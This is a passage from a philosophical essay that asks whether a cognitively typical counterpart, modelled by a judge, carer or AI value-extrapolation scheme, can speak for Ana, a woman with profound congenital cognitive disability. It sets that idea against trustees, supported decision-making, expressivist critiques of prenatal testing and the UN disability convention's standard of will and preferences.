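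Nussbaum concedes that the guardian would use his own judgement and that bringing the disabled person into the jury room would be pointless. What matters to her is that the person's name is in the pool and that the person has an equal chance to perform this civic function. Wasserman and McMahan answer that the person would have an equal chance of receiving the summons but no chance of performing the function. They think it would be more respectful to call the next person on the list. They also wonder what would happen if the court summoned Ana and her guardian for the same trial, and he voted to acquit in his own name and to convict in hers.

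The political philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would also have trustees represent people who cannot assess their own interests. But as Wasserman and McMahan explain, Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe this as excluding those people from the vote, and accept that it may carry some stigma. Their trustee and Nussbaum's guardian might cast the same vote, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe the arrangement more accurately. Nussbaum's best argument, that nobody weighs these citizens' interests, supports their version just as well.

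### The counterpart's conclusions

The counterpart's endorsement counts as Ana's only if what the counterpart does is already Ana's doing. A modeller might say that the counterpart does better than a guardian because she understands the candidates, makes a judgement and endorses it, so the vote contains everything that Wasserman and McMahan found missing. The modeller would still have to show that the counterpart's acts are Ana's.

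Even if the person and their imagined, cognitively typical counterpart are the same individual, that is not enough to show that the counterpart's wishes are the person's own voice. A woman of 40 may be very glad that her parents moved to Canada when she was two, but she did not take part in the decision, even though she is the same individual as the two-year-old. The counterpart's approval, unlike hers, never actually happens. Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, quote a complaint by Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill that proxy consent replaces a person's actual consent with somebody else's, or with consent that might be given "by somebody with different capacities", a description that fits the unimpaired counterpart exactly.

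Ana also doesn't guide the model. Her carers' records would influence it, but only as the facts of a woman's life influence a biography that someone else writes. Ana can't tell the modeller that he has misunderstood her view of death, or switch to another modeller.

A typical adult can do these things. If a system concluded that a man's extrapolated volition opposed his plans for revenge, it could show him the reasoning, and he could accept or reject it. Some of CEV's conclusions would be too remote for anyone alive to understand, and in those cases the objection applies to everyone's extrapolated volition, not just Ana's. But typical adults can still authorise a procedure without understanding every result, as they do when they hire an accountant, and Ana cannot. Including her counterpart on the same terms as everyone else's would therefore treat her equally in the calculation without giving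 her the control that others could have over its use.

Wasserman and McMahan contrast surrogacy with facilitated communication, in which a helper assists someone, often an autistic person, to type. People disagree about how to test who is really the author, but they agree that it counts against the disabled person's authorship if the message contains information she could not have known. A message from Ana's counterpart about remission rates would fail this test. Wasserman and McMahan go further, arguing that the question of authorship can't arise for someone who is unable to form the beliefs in the message.

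The problem is much less serious for people who were once competent. Brother Fox had told his community that he did not want a respirator, so the courts that approved its removal were upholding his own decision. Wasserman and McMahan mention the philosopher James Nelson's suggestion that such past statements are a present part of the patient's "extended mind". Someone with a profound congenital cognitive disability has never made such statements.

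### A trustee who works like an artificial limb

In a 2009 article that Wasserman and McMahan quote at length, Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed that a trustee's reasoning could serve as a mental prosthesis, doing some of a person's thinking without taking over. People already think with the help of notebooks, memory tricks and each other. An artificial leg does part of the work of a missing one, but we still say that the person walks. The trustee would build up an account of what is good for a particular person from her own responses.

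Silvers and Francis require that the person be the "sole inspiration" for the account and that every part of it be specific to her. According to McCarthy and Howard's *Supported Decision-Making*, Silvers and Francis also wanted the account to contain nothing of the trustee's personality, and wanted trustees who had no personal stake in the role. The trustee still had to keep presenting alternatives and revising the account, since rejecting an idea without offering another would not be enough.

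Suppose Ana's trustee notices that she relaxes in warm water and concludes that she would like to swim every week. At the pool she goes rigid. He thinks it may be the noise, so he tries a quiet hour on Sunday morning, and she floats happily. Then a new helper takes her and she clings to the rail, so he writes down that she needs someone she knows. After a year, his account of what is good for Ana would suit very few other people.

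Unlike a model of an unimpaired counterpart, the trustee adds reasoning to Ana's life without giving her new values. Silvers and Francis used an example from athletics to explain the limits on such help. They accepted a ban on wheels in running races because a runner on wheels is no longer doing the same thing. By that standard, the counterpart is hardly a prosthesis and is closer to another athlete running under Ana's name.

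Wasserman and McMahan object that a suit is the tailor's work, however well it fits. The customer supplies the measurements and may say that the sleeves are tight, but this doesn't make him a co-creator. To co-author an account of her good, Ana would have to assess the trustee's formulations or suggest changes, even without words. Wasserman and McMahan think no one with a radical cognitive limitation can do this.

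They are right about the account as a whole. When Ana goes rigid, she gives the trustee evidence about whether a sentence on the place of swimming in her life is true, but she is not disputing the sentence. They add that a dog could give a patient owner equally detailed evidence, so such feedback doesn't show that people like Ana share in human life in a way that animals cannot.

But ending a swim is different from forming an account of the good. If Ana pulls towards the steps and the helper takes her out, she has ended the swim, and it would be odd to say that only the helper did. In their example of the arm, Wasserman and McMahan allow that a woman is moving her arm with help if she contributes to the movement or directs it. She doesn't need a theory of why she is moving it. By that standard, Ana can't direct a vote, but she can direct much of what happens to her body and during her day.

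Correcting the fit is therefore enough to make a decision partly hers when she can feel the result, her reaction comes in time to change it, and the people with her are willing to change it. The swim meets all three conditions. The treatment meets them only in part, because her carers could see her distress and stop, but she could not react to the extra year until after the pain needed to gain it. Her guardian's vote meets none of them. She might feel the effects of an election years later, if the pool closed, but nothing she did then would be a response to the vote.

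### Objecting without words

McCarthy and Howard also want to start from the actual person, but they think the prosthesis is the wrong model. People often trust a particular friend or sister because she cares about them and has her own judgement, and a trustee with no personality would lack what makes such a person trustworthy. They use an octopus as their model instead, because its arms explore with some independence while its brain coordinates them. They want to prevent domination, by which they mean a trustee's power to make decisions that have no proper connection to the person's own outlook.

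McCarthy and Howard call this outlook an evaluative perspective. It consists of stable attitudes to people, activities and things that together form a distinctive way of dealing with the world, even if the person has never examined them. Ana's love of water and her wariness of strangers would probably qualify. They count a decision as endorsed if the trustee can publicly justify it by this perspective, the patient has had an opportunity to contest it, and nobody can interpret her as contesting it. She should also have regular chances to accept or refuse the trustee, without having to explain a refusal. If Ana turns away from a new helper every morning for a fortnight, she is refusing that helper, and her carers can act on this without knowing why.

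The weak point is that a person can fail to object because she doesn't know that anything has happened. If Ana's guardian sells her shares, she will go on listening to her music, but that should not count as endorsement. McCarthy and Howard require a real opportunity to contest, which Ana does not have over her shares or her vote. They also say that their discussion applies primarily to patients whose behaviour clearly indicates an evaluative perspective. So their approach is a good way to decide about swimming and helpers, but it can't justify treating silence about an election as consent. It would have given John Storar's attempts to pull out the needle far more weight than New York's highest court did.

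McCarthy and Howard reject substituted judgment because it has the surrogate follow an imagined patient's wishes without requiring the surrogate to find out what the actual patient thinks. They quote Kristina Chew, whose son Charlie is autistic and speaks very little, as saying that she writes about him knowing she may be very wrong about what he experiences. She also says that people who have difficulty understanding such children are tempted to replace the children's voices with their own.

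A fluent counterpart makes this temptation worse. Carers who already have a clear answer from the model may stop looking for one from Ana. That would be a serious loss if she understood more than they realised, and people have often been wrong about this. Bérubé recalls that the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1994 that parents could not expect a child with Down syndrome to appreciate science fiction or learn a foreign language. Bérubé's son Jamie grew up to love *Star Wars* and to ask for goat's cheese in French. Bérubé had made a similar mistake himself when he wrote that Jamie would never be able to tell John Lennon's songs from Paul McCartney's. Jamie's disability is far milder than Ana's, so his case is little evidence of what she can do, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's answer about her as final.

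### Authenticity instead of agency

The philosopher Daniel Brudney offers a possible way to avoid the problem of agency. Most bioethicists assume that surrogates ask what a patient would choose because they want to respect her autonomy. In *Beyond Autonomy and Best Interests*, Brudney (2009) argues that the question gets its moral force from a value other than autonomy or best interests.

That value is authenticity. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains how Brudney and the bioethicist John Lantos distinguish it from agency. Agency is the capacity to choose for reasons, and a person exercises it in every choice. Authenticity means building a life that accords with one's distinctive beliefs and values, which takes many choices. A person can exercise agency without acting authentically, as when a patient refuses lifesaving treatment for reasons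 that contradict the way she has always lived.

If authenticity is what matters, a surrogate's decision may still count as Ana's own, though she neither guides nor endorses it. An unconscious patient who left no instructions doesn't guide her surrogate either, but a decision can still fit the life she made. The surrogate's decision could be Ana's in roughly the way that a room full of her favourite things is hers, even if somebody else arranged it.

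Brudney has since become more doubtful about asking what a patient would choose. *Better Guidance for Surrogates* (2019) reports his view that this conception of the surrogate's task is impossible, and that the task is really to consider the patient's best interests. The *American Journal of Bioethics* published a further article by him, with replies, in November 2025. According to the journal's editorial in Bioethics Today, Brudney argues that the answer to what he calls the Hypothetical Question matters more for some patients than for others, depending on how consistent their values were over time, how well those values fitted together, how far the patients affirmed them on reflection, and how committed they were to them.

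Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, is not especially devout, and has belonged to several faiths. On the usual view, doctors should withhold blood from both. Brudney thinks that what the patient would choose comes close to settling the matter for the first man but may carry little weight for the second, so it is a mistake to treat every patient like the first.

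Some who replied insisted on working out what the patient would have wanted and doing it, but Sulmasy and Snyder criticised the false accuracy and certainty of such claims. Weiss Goitiandia and Batten wrote that surrogates struggle both to discover a patient's values and to derive a decision from them. The editors thought only Lantos fully faced Brudney's point that some uncertainty would remain even if people communicated their values better. They also took Brudney to suggest that authenticity is part of what makes a person's life go well, which would make it one of that person's interests after all.

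These discussions concern patients who once had values to consult. Ana's love of water has lasted 30 years and fits well with her other tastes, but she has never affirmed it on reflection or committed herself to a plan of life. By Brudney's measures, what she would choose should therefore carry less weight than the recent convert's answer. Her counterpart might do very well on all of these measures. A modeller could make the counterpart a lifelong Witness who has thought hard about her faith, but those convictions would be the counterpart's and would not make Ana's life any more authentic.

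Even a person who has never reflected on her values can have a life that is authentic in a weaker sense, because it suits her particular attachments. As a rough check, if Ana's care plan would suit the woman in the next room equally well, it probably reflects very little of Ana. By this check, a quiet swim on Sunday morning with a helper she knows is distinctively Ana's, which gives her carers a reason to choose a smaller home near the pool over a larger one with no pool nearby. This weaker sense also fits the view that authenticity is one of her interests, since nobody has to say what she would have chosen.

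Such a standard needs some care, because people can become attached only to what they have experienced. Someone who has spent 50 years on one ward may seem to want nothing except the ward. Silvers and Francis were right that a trustee should keep offering new things.

Carter (2025), in *Determining the Authentic Interests of People Living with Dementia*, goes further than Brudney, arguing that authenticity is the only principle substitute decision-makers need and that it always favours substituted judgment. This may work for dementia, but for Ana the only evidence would be the attachments she already has.

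### What a representative can claim

International rules on medical research already treat imagined consent differently from actual consent. Sim and Wrigley report that under the Declaration of Helsinki, people who cannot consent may join a study only if it is likely to benefit them or involves minimal risk and burden. Competent adults can volunteer out of generosity for studies that meet neither condition, and a decent, cognitively typical Ana might well do the same. If her counterpart's consent counted as Ana's own, the rule would deny Ana a freedom that other people have. The rule seems right because a researcher who put Ana through something painful to help future patients would be relying on generosity she had never shown.

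The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, allows research with more than minimal risk and no likely benefit to the participant only if she can consent or has signed an advance directive. It makes no exception for people who would have signed one if their minds had been different.

Sim and Wrigley would let a proxy weigh duties to the person against benefits to society. Ana's guardian could then enrol her in a useful study that involved one extra blood sample, and say openly that he thought it was justified, without having to claim that she had volunteered.

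A person who can take some part in the decision should do so. Cureton (2026), in *David Wasserman and Supported Decision-Making in Research*, describes an emerging approach that aims to let people with cognitive disabilities join studies without handing their decisions to a legal representative by default. Wasserman, a major organiser of the workshop behind this work, had doubts about surrogates but not about support in general. Even someone who can't consent to a study may be able to show that she wants the session to stop.

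A trustee can represent Ana's interests in an election, a care meeting or a courtroom, as Scanlon's trustee would by objecting to cold baths. Someone who knows her well can also represent the will she does have by explaining what she is reaching for or trying to get away from, and others can check this by watching her. But nobody can report her opinion of a candidate or her decision about another year of life, because she has neither. If her guardian thinks she should have the treatment, he can say it is best for her and explain how he weighed the pain, and her doctors or her brother can tell him he is wrong.

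## Does the method demean disabled people?

A guardian who says the treatment is best for Ana is giving his opinion about the woman he knows, whereas a judge or designer who consults her unimpaired counterpart asks what she would want if she had no disability. Disabled people might reasonably find this insulting, because it can suggest that someone like Ana deserves a hearing only when she is imagined without her disability. Philosophers call this kind of objection an expressivist critique, because it condemns a practice for the demeaning message it sends about disabled people. The critique comes from a long-running dispute about prenatal testing.

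### The argument about prenatal testing

Disability-rights advocates developed a critique of prenatal testing in the 1990s. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, published a summary of it with Erik Parens in 2000 and repeated it in *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing* (Asch 2003). They argued that discrimination is the main problem disabled people face, and that prenatal diagnosis encourages everyone to blame the disability instead. In their view, parents who reject an otherwise wanted child because of a disability suggest that they could not accept a child who departed much from their hopes, and they often base the decision on mistaken beliefs about raising a disabled child.

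The charge about messages grew out of these claims. Asch wrote that disabled people already work hard every day to live in a society not designed with them in mind, and that it is "demoralizing" to learn that this society would rather solve the problem by detection and abortion. She did not direct the charge at parents. *Prenatal diagnosis and selective abortion* (Asch 1999) takes a pro-choice position and asks for better information, and in 2003 she said that outsiders should not treat a couple's decision as a message addressed to them.

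Asch directed her criticism at the people who develop, promote and pay for prenatal tests. Wasserman and Asch (2006), in *The Uncertain Rationale for Prenatal Disability Screening*, mention that an American government institute reportedly spent $15 million on a study of early screening for Down syndrome. Asch was also troubled by what Abby Lippman and Benjamin Wilfond found when they compared what genetic counsellors told different families about Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. Parents already raising a child with one of these conditions heard about school, play and friendships, while prospective parents who could still end the pregnancy heard mostly about medical complications.

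Campbell and Stramondo (2023), in *Expressed Ableism*, give the argument about messages in roughly this form:

1. Choosing against disability expresses something negative or disrespectful about disabled people.
2. There is a moral reason not to express such things.
3. So there is a moral reason not to choose against disability.

The conclusion is modest, since other reasons may outweigh this one. Writers disagree about what the message is. Some think it is that disabled people's lives are not worth living, or that disabled people should not exist. Others think it is that disabled people are worth less than other people, or that they are nothing more than one unwanted trait. Campbell and Stramondo don't think this disagreement defeats the argument. They give the example of Rebecca Cokley, a woman with dwarfism. During her caesarean section, the anaesthetist suggested to her obstetrician that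 they might as well tie her tubes. Nobody can say exactly which belief lay behind the remark, but it was plainly disrespectful.

### Do acts carry messages?

The philosopher James Lindemann Nelson compared prenatal testing with the Confederate flag that flew over South Carolina's statehouse. The flag had a fairly clear meaning, and African Americans could reasonably find it offensive. Nelson argued that a couple's decision about a pregnancy has no such meaning, and that even the social practice of offering more and more tests has a much less clear one. Asch agreed about the couple but not about the practice. She thought counsellors make their view of disability clear enough when they describe the same condition differently depending on whether an abortion is still possible.

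Campbell and Stramondo mostly side with Nelson. They point out that "expressing a message" could mean that a person intends to communicate it, that an act reveals what the person thinks, or that the act has a meaning in a society regardless of what the person thinks. Few people end a pregnancy to insult anybody. Some do reveal contempt, such as a parent who fears that a child with Down syndrome would not fit in at the country club, but others worry about money or about who will look after the child after they die. As for social meaning, most Americans know too little about forced sterilisation and other abuses of disabled people to connect a present-day abortion with those abuses.

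Campbell and Stramondo limit this last point to the United States, and opinion in Norway seems to be different. *Attitudes to prenatal screening among Norwegian citizens* found strong support for the country's abortion law, and a majority appeared to favour early screening for all pregnant women. Yet respondents also appeared to think these services send signals and express degrading views of certain people, and they were less accepting of abortion when the questions mentioned Down syndrome. If most people in a country see a message in a practice, it is hard to insist that the practice has no meaning there. But the survey sampled the general public, so it does not show how disabled people themselves interpret the message.

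An act that hurts people may not be wrong. *Hurts, insults and stigmas* gives the example of people deeply distressed by any abortion. Few of us think their distress, by itself, should affect a stranger's decision about her pregnancy. This is a fair warning against counting hurt feelings, but Asch's complaint was about injustice as well as hurt. She thought the wrong view of disability leads people to spend money on tests instead of on making schools and workplaces more accessible.

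### Judging a trait or judging a person

Another common reply is that someone can dislike an impairment without thinking less of people who have it. Campbell and Stramondo say that Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and their co-authors defend preventing disability in this way. A doctor who urges pregnant women to take folic acid to help prevent spina bifida does not thereby look down on her patients who have it. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock added that a society can try to prevent disability and also provide for disabled people. She noted that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 became law while prenatal screening was spreading.

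Asch allowed that this was logically possible but did not think American society had managed it. A decade after the Act, disabled people were still less educated, less often employed and less involved in public life than other Americans. Her evidence shows that people who devalue a trait often mistreat those who have it, but not that testing is to blame, since disabled people faced exclusion long before anyone could test a fetus.

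Eva Kittay discussed the expressivist argument with her son Leo, the brother of her disabled daughter Sesha, in an exchange published in 2000 as *On the Expressivity and Ethics of Selective Abortion for Disability: Conversations with My Son*. Campbell and Stramondo list the piece among criticisms of the argument, although Kittay has devoted much of her career to defending people like Sesha. They cite it for the point that people can have decent reasons for choosing against disability, and for the remark that the argument would have more force against laws and policies than against individual choices. They also cite her 2019 book, *Learning from My Daughter*, as a leading challenge to the idea that one can promote such choices without disrespecting disabled people.

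*‘You are inferior!’ Revisiting the expressivist argument* (Hofmann 2017) contains the best response to the reply about traits. Hofmann observes that people choose against a condition because of characteristics they associate with living people who have it, not because of chromosomes. This makes it harder to claim that the choice has nothing to do with those people. He concludes that the expressivist argument keeps "a strong bite".

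Hofmann is right about where the picture comes from, but a picture of living people need not involve contempt. A couple who decide against a fourth child may be thinking of the tired family next door with four children, and nobody would say they had insulted fourth children. Hofmann could answer that this couple don't want any more children, whereas the other couple want a child but not one like this. That difference is real and explains why the choice can hurt, but whether the choice is also disrespectful depends on why the couple don't want a child like this.

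### A hearing for the imagined woman

Campbell and Stramondo define choosing against disability broadly enough to include parents who try to cure a child and proxies who decide for someone else. They do not discuss imagining a disabled person without her disability to find out what she wants, so applying the critique to Ana's counterpart takes it further than they do.

The adapted argument would be that people express the view that Ana doesn't count as she is if they give weight to her wishes on complex matters only after imagining her without her disability. It would add that there is a moral reason not to express this view.

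Some of the original messages don't apply to this method. Nobody prevents Ana from existing, and she goes on living as before while designers build a model of her that has language and opinions. Unless the model's output favours her death, using it does not suggest that her life isn't worth living. It could still suggest that she is worth less than other people, or that one trait outweighs everything else about her. A designer would send the second message by ignoring 30 years of Ana's preferences because she cannot speak.

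In other ways the critique fits Ana better than it fits a fetus. Some critics reject the original argument because fetuses differ from born persons, a challenge that *Prenatal Testing for Selection against Disabilities* (Mahowald 2007) examines. That objection does not apply to Ana, who is a grown woman with tastes and attachments that other people know. Hofmann's point is also stronger in her case, because the modeller is taking away characteristics of a particular living person.

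What some philosophers have written about cognitive disability makes the method more likely to seem insulting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no serious philosopher argues that blind people or wheelchair users have a lower moral status, but several question the status of people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Some philosophers hold that full moral status requires self-consciousness and the ability to reason about what to do. Because the method adds these abilities before counting a person's wishes, its designers may seem to agree. They could reply that the cognitively typical counterpart is only a calculation. But in a similar dispute over thought experiments, disability scholars have told philosophers that readers will take the words to refer to actual people, whatever the philosophers stipulate.

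Still, imagining a disabled person without the disability can't be demeaning in itself, because defenders of disabled people do it too. According to Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, Kittay regards children with the most severe disabilities as persons who could have been healthy in more fortunate circumstances. He explains that parents mourn when a child turns out to be so disabled, but not when a supposed pregnancy turns out to be a tumour. Here the healthy child the parents imagine is a reason to care for the actual one. The modeller instead uses a similar thought to obtain wishes that may compete with the actual person's.

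Campbell and Stramondo would replace the expressivist argument with two narrower ones, both useful here. One is that we have a reason not to do things people will see as contemptuous of disabled people when this is likely to make disabled people worse off. They cite research linking perceived discrimination to worse mental and physical health. Ana can't read a court judgment or a design document, so any contempt they seem to express can't lower her opinion of herself. But it could affect how a new helper treats her, and it could hurt people with milder disabilities who read such documents.

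This argument is usually weak against individuals, because one couple's decision hardly affects what a society thinks. Campbell and Stramondo cite an estimate that 88 per cent of prospective parents in Europe, and about 85 per cent in the United States, choose abortion after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, and one couple more or fewer would not change how anyone saw those figures. But a legal standard or the design of a powerful AI system is a single decision that applies to everybody, so the people who make it can't plead that their contribution is too small to matter. They also have to explain it in public.

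Their other argument is that we have a reason not to act out of contempt for disabled people, even if nobody ever finds out. By this standard, whether the method is respectful depends on why someone uses it. The Massachusetts court imagined a competent Joseph Saikewicz because it wanted him to have the same right to refuse treatment as anyone else. A designer might likewise use the counterpart because he wants Ana to have the same say as everyone else. But a designer who used it because he found the actual Ana's wishes too trivial to bother with would be acting from contempt, even if his system produced the same output.

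### Why Sinclair can object and Ana cannot

In 1993 the autistic writer Jim Sinclair told parents that when they wish their child were not autistic, they are wishing for a different child. This is doubtful as a claim about numerical identity, at least for gradual changes, but the complaint doesn't depend on that claim. A child who hears the wish learns that her parents would prefer someone with different interests, pleasures and ways of dealing with people. Campbell and Stramondo report that many disabled people see their condition as an integral part of who they are, so being told that others dislike only the condition doesn't reassure them.

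They also tell the story of Deborah Kent, a writer who has been blind since birth. When her husband discovered that their first baby could see, he rushed to telephone her parents with the good news. Kent listened to them celebrate and said very little. Nobody had criticised her, and her husband had good reason to be glad for the baby, but she still remembered the pain years later.

Sinclair can say all this as an autistic person, explain which changes would be unwelcome, and answer parents who disagree, but Ana cannot. Nobody can truthfully report that she identifies with her disability or that she would like to be rid of it. If an activist says Ana is proud to be as she is, the activist has invented an opinion for her, just as the modeller has.

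Other disabled people do not automatically speak for Ana either. Campbell and Stramondo acknowledge that disabled people can be prejudiced about disabilities they don't share, and that many people with physical disabilities keep their distance from people with intellectual ones. Asch's experience is also a poor guide to Ana's. Asch writes that people born with a disability know very well what they lack, because others have told them all their lives, often in tones of pity. Ana may notice pity in somebody's voice, but as far as anyone can tell, she doesn't know what it is about.

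Parents cannot settle whether the wish for a typical child is insulting, though their views are worth having, because people who know a disabled person well may notice an insult that strangers would miss. If researchers asked parents of children with Down syndrome whether they would cure the condition, one mother might say yes because she worries about who will help her son when she is gone, and another might say no because she loves her son as he is. These would be the parents' answers, not their children's. Most people with Down syndrome have a mild or moderate disability, so researchers could ask many of them directly, but even their answers would reveal little about a woman who has never had language. The question is also different because a cure would change the son himself, while modelling a counterpart would not.

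One part of Sinclair's complaint applies to Ana. Parents preoccupied with the child they might have had may pay too little attention to the one they have, and carers who consult a fluent model of Ana may likewise pay too little attention to Ana herself.

### Idealising everyone

Defenders of modelling a cognitively typical counterpart have a good reply to the charge that they single out disabled people. CEV would extrapolate everybody's wishes, and as Moret points out, ordinary humans also lack the capacities that extrapolation requires. At most, the method implies that nobody is yet wise enough to decide the future, which doesn't insult disabled people in particular.

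An invented scale illustrates the reply. If a typical adult's knowledge and reasoning score 100, Ana's score 5 and those of a fully extrapolated mind score 10,000, the typical adult needs 9,900 more points and Ana needs 9,995, a difference of less than 1 per cent. A professor who felt insulted at being grouped with Ana would be objecting over a difference that is small compared with how far both are from the extrapolated mind.

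But the scale measures only how much the system adds, not what the additions do. More information gives a typical adult new facts to apply to wants he already has, as with the orange juice and the lemonade. To let Ana assess chemotherapy, the system would also have to supply most of the attitudes behind her answer.

For questions like this, adding typical cognition to Ana differs in kind from adding information to a typical mind, even though the abilities involved come in degrees and people acquire them gradually. Small steps can lead from having no opinion to having one. Someone who has never heard of chess has no opinion about the best opening move, not even a poor one, yet she can become an expert by improving gradually, without any single lesson making her one.

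On other questions there is no such difference. When Ana's carers take her to the pool, they add only a fact to a liking she already has. Whether the method requires drastic additions therefore depends on the kind of question rather than the kind of person. A typical adult might also need them before he could have any view on how minds unlike any now alive should govern themselves.

So the reply answers the charge that CEV singles people out, provided that its designers apply one procedure to everyone. It would fail if they first raised disabled people to a typical cognitive level and then extrapolated everyone, because the first step would apply only to disabled people and would make a typical mind a requirement for extrapolation.

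Courts can't defend the method by saying that they apply it to everyone. A competent patient may refuse an operation because she has misread a leaflet, or for a trivial reason. Her doctors can try to persuade her, but no judge will replace her decision with the one she would make if she were wiser. Judges ask what an idealized version of a patient would choose only if the patient is legally incompetent. They may have good grounds for this difference, since somebody has to decide for incompetent patients.

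Even a rule that applies to everyone can put some people at a disadvantage. Asch belonged to a tradition that attributes much of the disadvantage of disability to the way people design their surroundings. If the only way into a town hall is a flight of stairs, everyone must use the stairs, but a man in a wheelchair cannot. A procedure that counts only wishes approved by a reflective, language-using mind excludes Ana in a similar way. The method includes her by imagining a counterpart who has such a mind. Asch would presumably have asked why the designers had not found a way to count the wishes Ana expresses with her face and body.

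The comparison is limited because a ramp lets the man take part in the whole meeting, whereas counting Ana's present wishes would give her a say about noise, pain, water and company but no view on a treaty or a tax. Asch once wrote that some activities, such as reading abstract articles for someone with an intellectual disability, are "precluded by impairment alone". She later preferred to put her convictions differently, stressing how much of life remains open to disabled people. Both points apply to Ana, because her impairment does exclude her from some decisions but other people can exaggerate how many.

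### Insults and neglect

Two invented care homes show why the treatment of residents matters as well as the message a method sends. At the first, the manager uses a computer model of each resident's unimpaired counterpart, and describes it in a brochure as giving residents "the voice they should have had". The brochure is insulting, but the staff follow the model only when a resident has no relevant wishes of her own, and if Ana stiffens when a helper touches her, the helper stops. At the second home, the staff have never heard of counterparts and use respectful language, but they wash Ana in lukewarm water because it is quicker, and ignore her when she cries.

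The second home treats Ana worse, because it ignores preferences she actually has and she suffers for it every day. The court cases support the same conclusion. The New York judges refused to imagine a competent John Storar, yet they gave less weight to his distress than the Massachusetts judges gave to the fear Saikewicz would have felt.

Ana's being unaware of the insult doesn't make it harmless. Campbell and Stramondo discuss strangers who secretly photograph people with dwarfism and pass the pictures around for a laugh. They think this wrongs the people photographed, even if those people never find out. Staff would likewise wrong Ana if they made fun of her life by giving her model silly opinions, although she would never know and her care might be as good as ever.

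The two wrongs need different remedies. To correct the message, the first manager could rewrite the brochure, admit that the model is a guess, and explain that the home uses it to give residents more influence. None of this would help Ana at the second home, who needs someone to warm the water and watch her face. Campbell and Stramondo concede that their argument from harm does not apply to someone who avoids giving the impression of contempt. A designer could therefore avoid their objection by never telling anyone that his system uses counterparts, even if the system still overruled what Ana wants.

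The most serious case is when the two wrongs occur together. Suppose the modeller builds Ana's counterpart to value privacy and to think that a grown woman should bathe alone behind a closed door. Ana likes company in the bath and becomes frightened when she is alone. If the staff close the door, they deprive her of company she enjoys, because an imaginary woman with a typical mind would be embarrassed by it.

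## What could be used instead of an unimpaired counterpart?

The staff can decide whether to leave the bathroom door open without asking what a cognitively typical Ana would want. They have seen Ana's face when she has company and when she is alone, and they can leave the door open because of how she reacts, because company is good for her, or because they can predict how frightened she would be after ten minutes by herself. The designer of a powerful AI system could also leave Ana's wishes out of the calculation and rely on other people's concern for her. All four approaches would probably keep the door open, but they can lead to different decisions on harder questions, such as Ana's treatment.

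### The United Nations standard

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and make decisions that have legal effect, on an equal basis with others. According to the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014), governments must therefore replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which other people help a disabled person decide without deciding for them. If supporters cannot determine what an adult wants after "significant efforts", they must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the adult's best interests.

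Several of the committee's rules suit Ana well. Governments must make support available to people with the greatest needs, including those whose communication only a few people understand. Ana would have the right to refuse or replace a supporter at any time. Other people must also be able to challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring her wishes, so her brother would have somewhere to complain if he thought a helper was saying she was content just because it was easier.

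The committee gives much less guidance on interpreting someone who gives few signals. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, points out that the rule seems to require supporters to interpret what they have just failed to find out. He traces the wording to a submission in which a Canadian disability organisation made the more modest point that nobody can always interpret a person's will with certainty, but some interpretations are better than others. He concludes that the committee was asking people to keep interpreting even when it is difficult, as they do with everyone else.

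One way to do this is to infer what someone would want in a particular case from what she generally wants. Skowron attributes this approach to the legal scholars Anna Arstein-Kerslake and Eilionóir Flynn, whose work influenced the committee. Suppose Ana has to move house. Her supporters can't find out what she thinks of either house, but they know that she loves water and is afraid of strangers. They choose the house that is near the pool and where her present helpers can still work. These two facts about her are enough here because both favour the same house.

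Ana's fear of strangers' hands counts against the treatment, while her love of the things she would live to enjoy counts in favour of it. Her supporters would become surer of both facts by watching her for another year, but they wouldn't learn which matters more.

Mary Donnelly, another legal scholar, objects that the standard "refuses to acknowledge that there are things that we do not, and cannot, know". Skowron thinks this is a strong objection to the view that the best interpretation is simply the most accurate one. He rejects that view because interpreting people can change what they want. In his example, a man isn't sure what to eat until his friend mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and then he wants fish. A controlling carer can also change what a person wants by asking "are you really sure?" whenever the person acts independently. She may eventually report accurately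 preferences that she has helped to wear down.

Skowron would therefore judge an interpretation by the rights in the Convention as well as by its accuracy. A care home that never took Ana swimming could truthfully report that she had never shown a wish to swim, but it would still have interpreted her badly. Adding the rights is an improvement, but it brings back judgements about what people in general should have. The rights also include life and physical integrity, which favour different decisions in Ana's case.

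The committee's rules on medical consent are even harder to apply to Ana. Governments must not allow substitute decision-makers to consent to treatment for disabled people, and the committee recommends that nobody make decisions about a person's physical integrity without her free and informed consent. Ana cannot give informed consent to anything. Taken literally, the rules would stop her doctors from treating even a toothache unless her supporters' interpretation counted as her consent. Counting it as consent would be close to the fiction that a Massachusetts court relied on when it said Brandon would have approved of electric shocks.

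The United Nations (2018) made the rule stricter by correcting one word. The 2014 text joined three features of substitute decision-making with "and". The correction changed this to "or", so basing a decision on objective best interests is now enough by itself to count as substitute decision-making. However, the committee's comments do not bind governments. Australia ratified the Convention with a declaration that it may still allow others to decide for a person as a last resort.

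### How supporters respond

The Australian researcher Joanne Watson has studied what supported decision-making involves for people with severe or profound intellectual disability. *Assumptions of Decision-Making Capacity* (Watson, 2016) draws on a study of five people and the relatives, friends and staff who supported them. These circles of support had 33 participants, and each case lasted three to six months, according to *Choice and Control within Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS)* (Watson, 2017). She used interviews, group discussions, questionnaires and observation.

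Watson found that the disabled person expressed preferences, not always intentionally, through movements, sounds, muscle tone, gaze or changes in breathing. The supporters' role was to notice, interpret and act on these expressions. A helper who sees Ana stiffen and understands why, but goes on washing her, has failed to act on what she expressed.

Supporters who believed that the person could lead a self-directed life with help were mostly more responsive. Watson concludes that changing supporters' attitudes should be a priority, and low expectations seem common. She cites a survey of more than 1,000 teachers in which those with the most severely disabled students rated their students' capacity to make decisions much lower than other teachers did. But responsiveness could also shape attitudes, since a supporter who notices more responses may come to think more highly of the person, and five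 cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

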